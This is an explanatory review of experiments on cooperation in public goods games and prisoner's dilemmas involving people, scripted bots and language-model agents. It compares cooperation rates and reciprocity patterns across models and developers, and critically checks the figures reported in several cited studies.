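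The bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Some groups were told that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a person, but nobody knew which rule it followed. After each round, participants saw the group's total and their own earnings, without a breakdown by player.

The bot's rule made no significant difference to what people gave. With every rule, average contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40. In the main analysis, compared with the bot that always contributed, people gave 2.8 tokens less with the matching bot (95% confidence interval from 8.2 less to 2.6 more) and 1.1 tokens more with the free-riding bot (from 4.5 less to 6.7 more).

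The always-contributing bot had no effect, which fits Hintze and Adami's prediction for mandatory cooperation. But the result for the matching bot doesn't count against copying, because the bot didn't make contributing profitable for a selfish person. Someone who contributed a token got back 0.375 directly and at most another 0.125 through the bot's later contributions, so they still lost at least half a token. A real test of copying would need more matching bots or a higher multiplier.

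The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. For each additional token the others had given on average in the previous round, participants gave about 0.14 tokens more. A bot that gives 100 tokens instead of none raises that average by 33, which should lead each person to give about 4.7 tokens more. An effect of this size is just outside the confidence interval for the free-riding bot, which ends at 4.5 tokens less. But the analysis holds the others' previous contributions constant. If these include the bot's, the analysis removes the main way the bot could influence people, and the interval is a poor measure of the bot's full effect. However, the unadjusted averages also overlapped, so a large effect seems unlikely.

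People hardly changed their behaviour, but the bot's rule still affected what they earned. A bot that gave everything added 37.5 tokens a round to each person's earnings, compared with a bot that gave nothing. This direct contribution matters to a developer or deployer who cares about the group's total, even if nobody follows the bot's example.

Whether participants thought the bot was a person or an AI made little difference. The estimated gap was 0.4 tokens, and Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any true effect is smaller than 5 tokens. They had not planned this test in advance. Their analysis also treats members of the same group as independent of each other, although there were only about 80 groups, so the uncertainty is probably larger than reported. About 19% of participants doubted the description of who was in the group, but excluding them did not change the main finding.

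#### When people can see what the agent does

Mutzner and colleagues think the label may have mattered so little because nobody could tell what the fourth player had contributed. In a two-player game, each player knows what the other did. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, either with another person or with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. People cooperated equally often with both in a one-shot game, but less with the agent when the game lasted a fixed number of rounds.

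The experimenters also recorded what participants expected their partner to do, which helps to explain the difference. When participants expected cooperation, they were more likely to defect against an agent than against a person, even though the agent was acting for another person. This suggests a risk in mandating cooperation that Hintze and Adami's model doesn't capture. In their model, agents that always cooperate leave the players' behaviour unchanged, but real people may take advantage of a partner they expect to cooperate.

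People don't always treat agents this way. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found high rates of cooperation when 126 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Participants could chat with the model and did not know when the game would end. Either feature could explain why they cooperated so much.

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared different kinds of agent more directly, in an experiment with 1,152 participants. The language-model agents had a selfish, cooperative or fair personality. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate with them about as often as with other people. Like the human participants, the fair agents sometimes broke promises to cooperate that they had made before the game. The cooperative agents did less well, which is further evidence that an agent's generosity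 alone doesn't make its partners generous. However, the fair agents didn't follow a copying rule, so their success doesn't confirm that part of the model.

An agent can also influence a group by changing who plays with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks, some of which included bots. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, the cooperation rate rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game. This worked better than adding bots that played tit-for-tat. The result resembles Burlando and Guala's finding that conditional cooperators give far more once they are grouped with each other. Hintze and Adami did not consider a policy of changing partners, since their agents can change only what they contribute.

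### Fixed cooperators among language models

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested mandatory cooperation on groups of language models. Each of their 108 sessions had ten agents, of which none, one or two were scripted "anchors" that contributed everything in every round. The other agents in a session all ran on the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, all of which have since been superseded. The experimenters also varied whether agents saw each other's contributions or only the average, and whether they were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds or go on indefinitely.

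Without anchors, agents began by contributing about 55% of their tokens, and this share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. With one anchor, the decline almost disappeared. With two, the share rose by about 1 point a round. These figures exclude the anchors' own contributions, so the other agents changed their behaviour. Making each agent's contributions public slowed the decline about as much as adding one anchor.

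It is less clear whether the anchors worked equally well when contributions were anonymous or when the agents knew when the game would end. Hu and colleagues plot these cases separately but do not give a numerical estimate for each. Their statistical model appears to use anonymous groups as its baseline. If so, the estimates above describe anonymous groups, and the anchors had an effect even when contributions were not public. There is no similar indication for games with a known end.

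These results seem to contradict Hintze and Adami, who found that agents which always contribute do not affect the others, but the two games differed. In Hu and colleagues' game, agents kept their earnings from one round to the next and could contribute them again, so a contribution also increased what others could give later. Hu and colleagues point out that each token returned only 0.3 to its contributor, but this counts only the return within the same round. If the other nine agents contribute half of what they have in every round, a token contributed now returns 0.3 at once, about 0.4 in the next round and about 0.75 in the round after that, for a total of more than one token. Early in the game, even a selfish agent could therefore gain by contributing, provided that the others kept contributing. Part of the rise may be a sensible response to the payoffs.

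The language models may also have been imitating the anchors or responding to a higher group average, as conditional cooperators do. Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict the others' average contribution and compared this with the agent's own contribution. In groups with anchors, agents underestimated the others' contributions, and on average they gave less relative to their predictions than agents in groups without anchors did. Hu and colleagues interpret this as free-riding on the anchors. On this evidence, the agents were not simply matching what they expected others to do.

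To test whether the effect lasted, the experimenters gave each agent one more game, a single round with "9 new strangers" and no anchors. The agent kept only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier rounds. Overall, agents that had played with anchors gave no more than the others. How much an agent gave depended mainly on its model. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of 10 tokens on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

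In one exception, GPT-4.1 gave more in the final game after playing with two anchors and public contributions. This could be a chance result, because each combination of conditions had only three runs and this was one of many comparisons.

Hu and colleagues conclude that anchors make language models comply for a while without giving them lasting cooperative values. The final game can't fully establish this, because it changed the incentives as well as the other players. In a single round with strangers, an agent can't increase its future earnings by contributing, and a conditional cooperator has no past contributions to respond to. A developer who wants agents to cooperate in such a game would therefore gain more by choosing a different model than by adding a few fixed cooperators beforehand.

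## Twenty-five models from seven developers in the same games

In Hu and colleagues' final game, how much an agent gave depended mainly on its model, but three models are too few to explain such differences. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (2026), Felipe Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on the same 38 games. The models scored similarly in coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso considers the developer the best predictor of how much a model cooperates, but his tables only partly support this.

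### The games, the prompt and the opponents

Ten of the 38 games measure cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one with Axelrod's payoffs and three with a temptation payoff of 4, 6 or 7. Three are public goods games for four players, who can each contribute up to 10 tokens. In the remaining three, players draw on a resource that collapses if they take too much, order food on a shared bill, or decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than 60% of them go. The other 28 games cover coordination, competition, strategic depth (how many steps of the others' reasoning a player anticipates), fairness, trust, negotiation and risk.

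Affonso took the layout of his prompts from *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues. Each prompt contains the rules, a history of earlier rounds and a request for the next move, with neutral letters for the options. It also gives the number of rounds, which is ten in most games, so a selfish player using backward induction would defect from the start. The partner stays the same throughout, which probably helps cooperation, since *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, found that repetition does much less to sustain it when partners change.

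The prompt seems to set no goal, such as earning as many points as possible. Affonso used no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually come before a conversation), and he lists goal framings among the variations he registered but did not run at scale. The scores therefore measure what a model does by default, before a deployer gives it a goal.

Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted programs, with five repetitions of each pairing. The nine frontier models, which cost 10 to 30 times as much per game, played only the scripted programs, once each per game. The scripts for the prisoner's dilemma include tit-for-tat, programs that always cooperate or always defect, and a "grim trigger", which cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects.

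Affonso reports 51,906 games in total, but also gives 54,560 for the smaller models alone and about 3,300 for the frontier models. The total is probably correct, because it equals the sum of his counts for individual models (47,969 for the smaller models and 3,937 for the frontier ones). The 54,560 figure may be the number of games he planned.

The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a model chose the cooperative action. Which action counts as cooperative is clear in the prisoner's dilemma but less so in a game where players can give anything from 0 to 10 tokens, or in the bar game, where staying at home helps others only if the bar would otherwise be full. A higher rate is not always better for the players. In a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 7, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they get by always cooperating.

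### Models differ much more in cooperation than in competition

Affonso measures the spread of scores with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Across the 25 models it was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. The same calculation on his published cooperation rates gives about 0.5. Comparing these coefficients is fairer than citing the 48-fold difference between the highest and lowest cooperation rates, because dividing by a lowest rate as small as 1.5 makes almost any ratio look large.

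A small spread shows that the models scored alike, but they may all have played poorly. Akata and colleagues found that earlier models did well in the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games such as "battle of the sexes", in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree on which.

| Developer | Frontier models (scripted opponents only) | Smaller models (scripts and other models) |
|---|---|---|
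| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; 2.0 Flash: 8.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.4: 48.4%; GPT-5.3: 23.0% | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| Others | – | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4%; Ministral 14B: 37.5%; DeepSeek R1: 36.6%; DeepSeek V3: 31.0%; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9% |

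The models with the highest and lowest rates differ in size as well as developer, and they faced different opponents. Among the frontier models, the highest rate is about three times the lowest.

The table leaves out two entries, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with "thinking" switched on, which makes the model reason at length before it answers. They are among the few entries in the dataset that differ from another in only one respect. Thinking made almost no difference to cooperation. With it on, the cooperation rates were 39.3% for Haiku and 26.5% for Flash.

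### How models respond to their partners

Affonso tested whether a model's cooperation depends on its partner by calculating how often the model cooperated after its partner had cooperated in the previous round, and how often it cooperated after its partner had defected. He pooled all ten cooperation games and all opponents, and described four types of model.

| Type | Example | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
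|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso classifies the 25 models by how often they cooperate after cooperation and after defection. Ten are strict reciprocators, which cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. Three are grudge-holders, which also cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection. Three are unconditional defectors, which cooperate less than 20% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. Only Llama is an anti-reciprocator, which cooperates more after defection than after cooperation. The other eight reciprocate more weakly and fall into two additional groups.

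The label "grudge-holder" is stronger than the data justify. Affonso compares these models to a grim trigger, but tit-for-tat never cooperates immediately after a defection either. The two strategies differ when a partner defects and then returns to cooperating, because tit-for-tat resumes cooperating while a grim trigger keeps defecting. Affonso's measure uses only the previous round, so it can't separate them cleanly. Gemini 3 Flash cooperates 83.6% of the time after its partner cooperates, which could be a sign of grudges, but the model also defects much more in the last round. Against a partner who always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player that defected only in round ten would have a rate of 8 out of 9, or 89%.

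The difference between the first two types is also small. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Affonso classifies as a grudge-holder, did so after 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 1.5% of defections, which fits his definition of a grudge-holder, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator.

#### Comparison with the human types

Most of the models respond like conditional cooperators, and the unconditional defectors resemble free-riders. No model cooperated regardless of what its partner did; the highest cooperation rate after a partner's defection was 24.1%, for Ministral 14B. Llama's pattern partly resembles that of the compensating agents that people programmed in Brussels, but the prisoner's dilemma has no target that would make compensating sensible.

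The comparison is loose because Affonso's measure does not rule out selfish motives, whereas Fischbacher and colleagues' one-shot game does. In a ten-round game, a selfish player who expects the partner to reciprocate can earn more by cooperating for a while. The shares of each type among models and among people are not comparable either. Twenty-one of the 25 models reciprocated to some degree, but the number of such agents in a group depends on which models deployers choose.

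Some of the odder patterns could come from models misunderstanding the game. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, checked for this with a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time on average, often because they were trying to match their partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated. Affonso's 38 games include no such check, so he can't tell whether a smaller model defects because it prefers to or because it has misread the payoffs.

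The same experiments suggest that a model's type, like a person's, can change with the setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an unconditional defector in Affonso's games, cooperating 8.3% of the time, but it cooperated at least 43% of the time in de Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Their payoffs made defection less tempting, they framed the game as a choice between two projects, and half of the partners played a generous strategy.

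#### What these responses mean for a pair of agents

Suppose two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play each other and respond at the rates in the table. Both cooperate in the first round, as the model did in all of Affonso's cooperation games. Each has a 93% chance of cooperating in round two, but only about 59% in round ten, because each defection tends to lead to another. If one deployer switches to GPT-5 Nano, the remaining copy of Claude would cooperate in only about one round in 20 after the first, so one deployer's choice of model can end cooperation by both agents.

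Affonso did not run either of these pairings, but his results for the smaller models agree with the calculation. Cooperative models cooperated less when he paired them with defecting ones. Most models also cooperated at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models. This need not mean that a model recognises itself. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that a model cooperates as much with a stranger as with a copy if it expects the stranger's choices to be correlated with its own.

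### The last round

A selfish player always defects in the last round, so behavior in that round helps distinguish selfish reciprocity from other kinds. Affonso reports cooperation by round for some of the models.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
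| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

He distinguishes three patterns. Some Claude models still cooperate more than half the time in round ten. He calls this terminal-value cooperation, meaning that the model treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates in most games until round nine and then always defects, as a selfish player would if it wanted to keep a good reputation for as long as it was useful. GPT-5 Nano almost always defects from the start.

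Affonso's abstract puts last-round cooperation among Anthropic's frontier models at 57%, but that figure matches the average only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 is left out. The average for all four models is 51%. The abstract also describes the newest Google models as cooperating until the last round, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in round nine in only 30.4% of its games.

The term "terminal value" also implies a motive that these numbers can't establish. A player that copies its partner's last move without thinking about the end would also show no last-round drop. Affonso notes that Claude models mention fairness and mutual benefit more often than others when they explain their moves. But de Melo and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

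In their own experiment, a 20-round game, the developers' models again differed in the last round. With a partner who had played generously, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated when it had read that its partner had a cooperative reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more when pictures of the partner's face showed a cooperative emotion, such as regret after exploiting the model. Google's models therefore do not always defect at the end, although Affonso's figures might suggest that they do.

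For a deployer, a model that cooperates to the end is a more reliable partner but also easier to exploit. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who knows that the other agent will cooperate in round ten can defect and get 5 points instead of 3, and the other agent's owner gets 0 points for that round.

### Changes between model generations

Affonso finds that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over three successive Google Flash models. All three Flash models played against other models in the larger design, and their results are good evidence of a change within that product line.

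The OpenAI comparison starts with GPT-4o Mini and ends with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. Within the Mini class, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then to 6.3%. Within the Nano class, it fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. Cooperation therefore declined within both classes of small OpenAI models, but less steeply than between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

Larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 returned to 48.4%, almost the same as GPT-4o Mini. Google's rate fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models changed by less than two percentage points between versions 4.5 and 4.6. With so few versions of each model, these changes are hard to call trends.

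To show what drift could mean in practice, Affonso imagines a firm that upgrades a purchasing agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. He writes that the new model "defects 33 times more frequently", which is wrong. The 33 is GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate divided by GPT-5 Nano's (50.3/1.5), so it describes a fall in cooperation, and for a different model. Defection nearly doubles, from 49.7% with GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% with GPT-5 Mini. Cooperation falls to an eighth of its former level, which is still a large change for a firm that expected the upgraded agent to behave like the old one.

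### How much the developer explains

The best evidence for Affonso's claim about developers comes from the frontier models, which all played scripted opponents. Each of the four Claude models cooperated more than any of the five models from Google and OpenAI. But the Claude models are closely related, so this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

The claim is weaker across all 25 models. Grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in the published cooperation rates (F test, p ≈ 0.12), but seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Grouping them as frontier or smaller models accounts for 36% (p ≈ 0.002). These tests are only a rough guide because models from the same developer are not independent, but they don't show that the developer is the main predictor.

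The frontier and smaller models differ in both size and opponents, and the response rates can be used to roughly estimate how much the opponents matter. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's partners. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. Opus cooperated 68% of the time, so the gap between them would shrink by almost half. This estimate may overcorrect, because Haiku's partners defect partly in response to its own defections. GPT-5 Nano would still cooperate less than 2% of the time with Opus's partners, so different opponents cannot explain its low rate.

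Model size probably affects cooperation too. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post about a tournament with more than 100 models and about 10,000 games, reports that larger models defect less than smaller ones in the same series.

Affonso also tested whether models from the same developer explain their moves in similar words. He calculated a silhouette score from the words each model used. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models resemble others from the same developer more than they resemble the rest. The overall score was 0.001, so the explanations did not generally group by developer. Anthropic's models were the exception, averaging 0.48. OpenAI's models averaged −0.60, which means they tended to resemble other developers' models more than each other.

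He suggests that Anthropic's consistency comes from "constitutional AI", a training method in which a model critiques and revises its answers according to written principles. He acknowledges that he can't establish the cause from his data. The developers' models also differ in training data and size, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates no more than some models from other developers.

#### Evidence from other tests

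A later study by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) also found that cooperation correlated most strongly with the developer, but it ranked the developers differently. He asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, and had each developer's model turn its strategies into code. He then simulated selection in a population of 12 agents, where those that earned more left more copies, until all 12 had the same attitude. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies led to the most cooperation overall and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to the least.

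The wording of the request mattered at least as much as the developer. When two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive, the share of runs in which the aggressive ones took over ranged from 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies to 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's under the standard prompt. A prompt that had Claude criticise and rewrite its own strategies raised its figure to 59%. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that his method mixes a model's tendency to cooperate with its skill at writing code, and that Google's two models differ considerably.

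Earlier rankings don't agree either. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes tournaments that researchers at King's College London and Oxford ran with small and sometimes older models. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, OpenAI's models were cooperative in those tournaments and Google's were aggressive. He also cites Vallinder and Hughes, who used a different game and found that Claude cooperated most and GPT-4o least. Results for Meta's models also vary. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games, but in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model cooperated more than people did in most rounds. If developers give their models a lasting tendency to cooperate, that tendency should not depend this much on the game and the model version.

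All nine of Affonso's frontier models now have successors, as do Google's Flash models and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of his 38 games on the newer models. The closest later test, by de Melo and colleagues in October 2026, includes one of his models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. All three faced the same scripted partners and cooperated at similar average rates (56.7% for Claude, 54.4% for GPT-5.2 and 52.3% for Gemini 3). The partner's strategy made far more difference. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% of the time with partners who cooperated just enough to exploit them.

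## Do human types describe language models in public-goods games?

Affonso pooled public goods games with two-player games, so his response rates don't show how models behave in groups. Other researchers have compared language models with people in group games, some by average contributions alone and others also by how players respond to each other. A model can match people's average contributions without responding to other players as people do.

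Suppose five agents each give 10 of their 20 tokens. They may always give 10, or they may be matching each other's contributions. If a free-rider replaces one of them, fixed givers will keep giving 10, but matchers will reduce their contributions towards zero as the average falls.

### What a label should tell a deployer

A label such as "conditional cooperator" is useful if it helps a deployer predict how an agent will act in an untested situation. The agent should respond to others in much the same way when the game, the wording or its partners change. The label should also help to predict the result in a new group.

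Human types meet this standard only in part, so a fair test shouldn't require language models to meet it more fully than people do. The best evidence for human types is Burlando and Guala's experiment, in which the types assigned in one week predicted what people gave in new groups a week later. According to *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the types that people show in contribution tables also often match how they play repeated games. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* found that types in the Honduran villages were fairly stable over time. Free-riders made up 25.9% of the players in groups with persistently low cooperation and were almost absent elsewhere, although this is partly true by definition, because a free-rider lowers the group's contributions. However, most of Gächter and colleagues' participants changed their answers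 when the payoffs changed.

Unconditional and conditional cooperators are also hard to tell apart among language models, because most experiments use self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same model. If all the copies cooperate, the experiment doesn't show whether the model would stop cooperating when its partners did.

### Groups that can punish and reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Each round began with every agent joining one of two groups, each with its own pool. Members of one group could also spend up to 20 extra tokens on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from another member. The prompt gave the agents no goal. If everyone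 contributed everything and nobody punished, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
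| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. The 92.9% figure is from the experiment's final rounds, while the models' figures are averages over the whole game.

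Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns. The first four models in the table became more cooperative over time. Contributions by o1-mini fell towards zero. With low or medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept giving about the same amount, often 10 tokens, whatever the outcome. Both o1-preview and o3-mini with high effort switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

Llama matched people's average contribution, but it and every other model rewarded more than they punished, while people did the opposite. The models' preference for rewards may be sensible, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, however, wonder whether the models understand deterrence. GPT-4o contributed five tokens less than Llama and still earned more. GPT-4o mini's contributions alone would have raised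 its average payoff to about 48.9 tokens, but its actual payoff was 7.5 tokens lower, probably because of punishment.

These results reveal little about types in the human sense. The researchers call an agent a free-rider if it gives 5 tokens or fewer, regardless of how it responds to others. The four patterns describe how whole groups of copies developed. Sanctions also change the incentives. In a group of seven, contributing all 20 tokens leaves an agent about 15.4 tokens worse off than contributing none. But if the other six each send three reward tokens to full contributors only, even a selfish agent should contribute everything. One of Llama's explanations mentioned this kind of benefit. The steady 10 tokens from o3-mini fit the human types worst, since Thöni and Volk found that people who give a substantial fixed amount are very rare.

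The paper's main claim is that reasoning models, those with built-in "thinking", cooperate less than others. All five reasoning entries are OpenAI models, but OpenAI's two other models gave more than any of them, so the developer alone can't explain the gap. But two of the five entries come from a single run each, and the paper compares different models. When Affonso switched thinking on and off within a single model, cooperation hardly changed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games between January and March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

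### Networks of people and networks of models

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares responses more closely. It repeats a large human experiment in which players are connected in a network and each chooses, once per round, whether to cooperate or defect with all of their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperate earn 7 points each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 10. Everyone else earns nothing, so a player facing a defector earns the same whether they cooperate or defect.

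The team first ran nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on a lattice, where 625 players had four neighbours each. Cooperation levels differed widely between models, and the team chose the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, for the rest of the study. Its match with humans on the lattice is therefore partly a result of that selection. A better test comes from the second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, and from control games in which everyone's neighbours changed each round.

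| Network | People: average cooperation (standard deviation) | Llama 4: average cooperation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Llama 4's average cooperation rates are within about 10 percentage points of the human ones, and its cooperation also fell early and then levelled off. But individual agents differed from each other much less than people did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the human results with those of imaginary players who all cooperate at random with the same probability, the human average. Starting from the right average gives these players an advantage,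 but they should still be easy to beat. In two of the four settings, they reproduced the distribution of individual cooperation rates better than Llama 4 did.

The agents' responses to their neighbours differed even more from people's. People's chance of cooperating rises roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. Llama 4's chance often changed more steeply. On the lattice, after it had defected, it became less likely to cooperate when more of its neighbours did. After it had cooperated, its response differed from people's by about 40 percentage points on average. This gap fell to about 26 points when the team replaced a fifth of the agents with random players. But random players don't respond to anyone, so adding them flattens the group's average response without making any language model respond more like a person.

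#### Fixed and changing partners

The table also shows the effect of changing players' neighbours, which prevents them from building relationships. People cooperated about 8 points less in both networks when their neighbours changed. Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less on the lattice but 5 points more on the uneven network.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* found a larger difference in a two-player game of 100 rounds, where people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Of five small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 always cooperated in both settings. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners, and Falcon's stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

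This test has several weaknesses. Each model seems to have played only one game per setting. The prompt described the model as "a human decision-maker" with limited ability to work out the best strategy. In the version with changing partners, the model was told that its opponent would change, but it faced an agent without a memory. The results therefore show how models react to a description of changing partners, which is fair to test because a deployed agent often learns about its partners only from its prompt.

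Qwen cooperated in every round, which is consistent with either unconditional cooperation or tit-for-tat. It earned the full 300 points with a fixed partner, so that partner must also have cooperated in every round, and a tit-for-tat player would never have had a reason to defect. Qwen also earned more than people in this setting, who averaged 212 points.

### Whether models change over the rounds

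People's contributions usually fall during a public goods game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether the same happens with Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models. He ran 360 combinations of model size, prompt and technical settings, and compared the results with the contributions of 96 people in St. Gallen who had played ten rounds in groups of four.

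In a separate test, Teo gave the agents a contribution table much like Fischbacher and colleagues'. For each additional token that the others gave on average, the largest instruction-tuned model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, depending on how much randomness he allowed in its output. This is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that he cites for human conditional cooperators, so that label fits the largest model well on this measure. Smaller models responded more weakly.

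The fit with human behavior is weaker in the repeated game. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens for every model size. Teo explains this with level-k theory, which classifies players by how deeply they reason about other players. A level-1 player, for instance, gives the best reply to someone who does not think strategically. He argues that a model settles on a level for a familiar kind of game and keeps it, without revising its expectations from round to round.

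However, contributions can rise even if every agent responds to the others. Suppose each agent gives a fixed amount plus 0.6 tokens for every token the others gave on average in the previous round, and everyone starts at 10. If the fixed amount is 2, contributions fall towards 5. If it is 4, they stay at 10, and if it is 6, they rise towards 15. The agents respond to each other equally strongly in all three cases. A group of copies may lack the free-riders and self-serving bias that bring human contributions down. So the models in Teo's results may still respond to what happens during the game, even though they don't reproduce the human decline.

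Behavior in the last round gives Teo's argument better support. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so the horizon had some effect. But when Teo announced the final round, the model still gave its usual amount in all but one of the settings he tried, whereas people typically give less at the end. Teo acknowledges that more capable models may behave differently, and Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round of Affonso's games.

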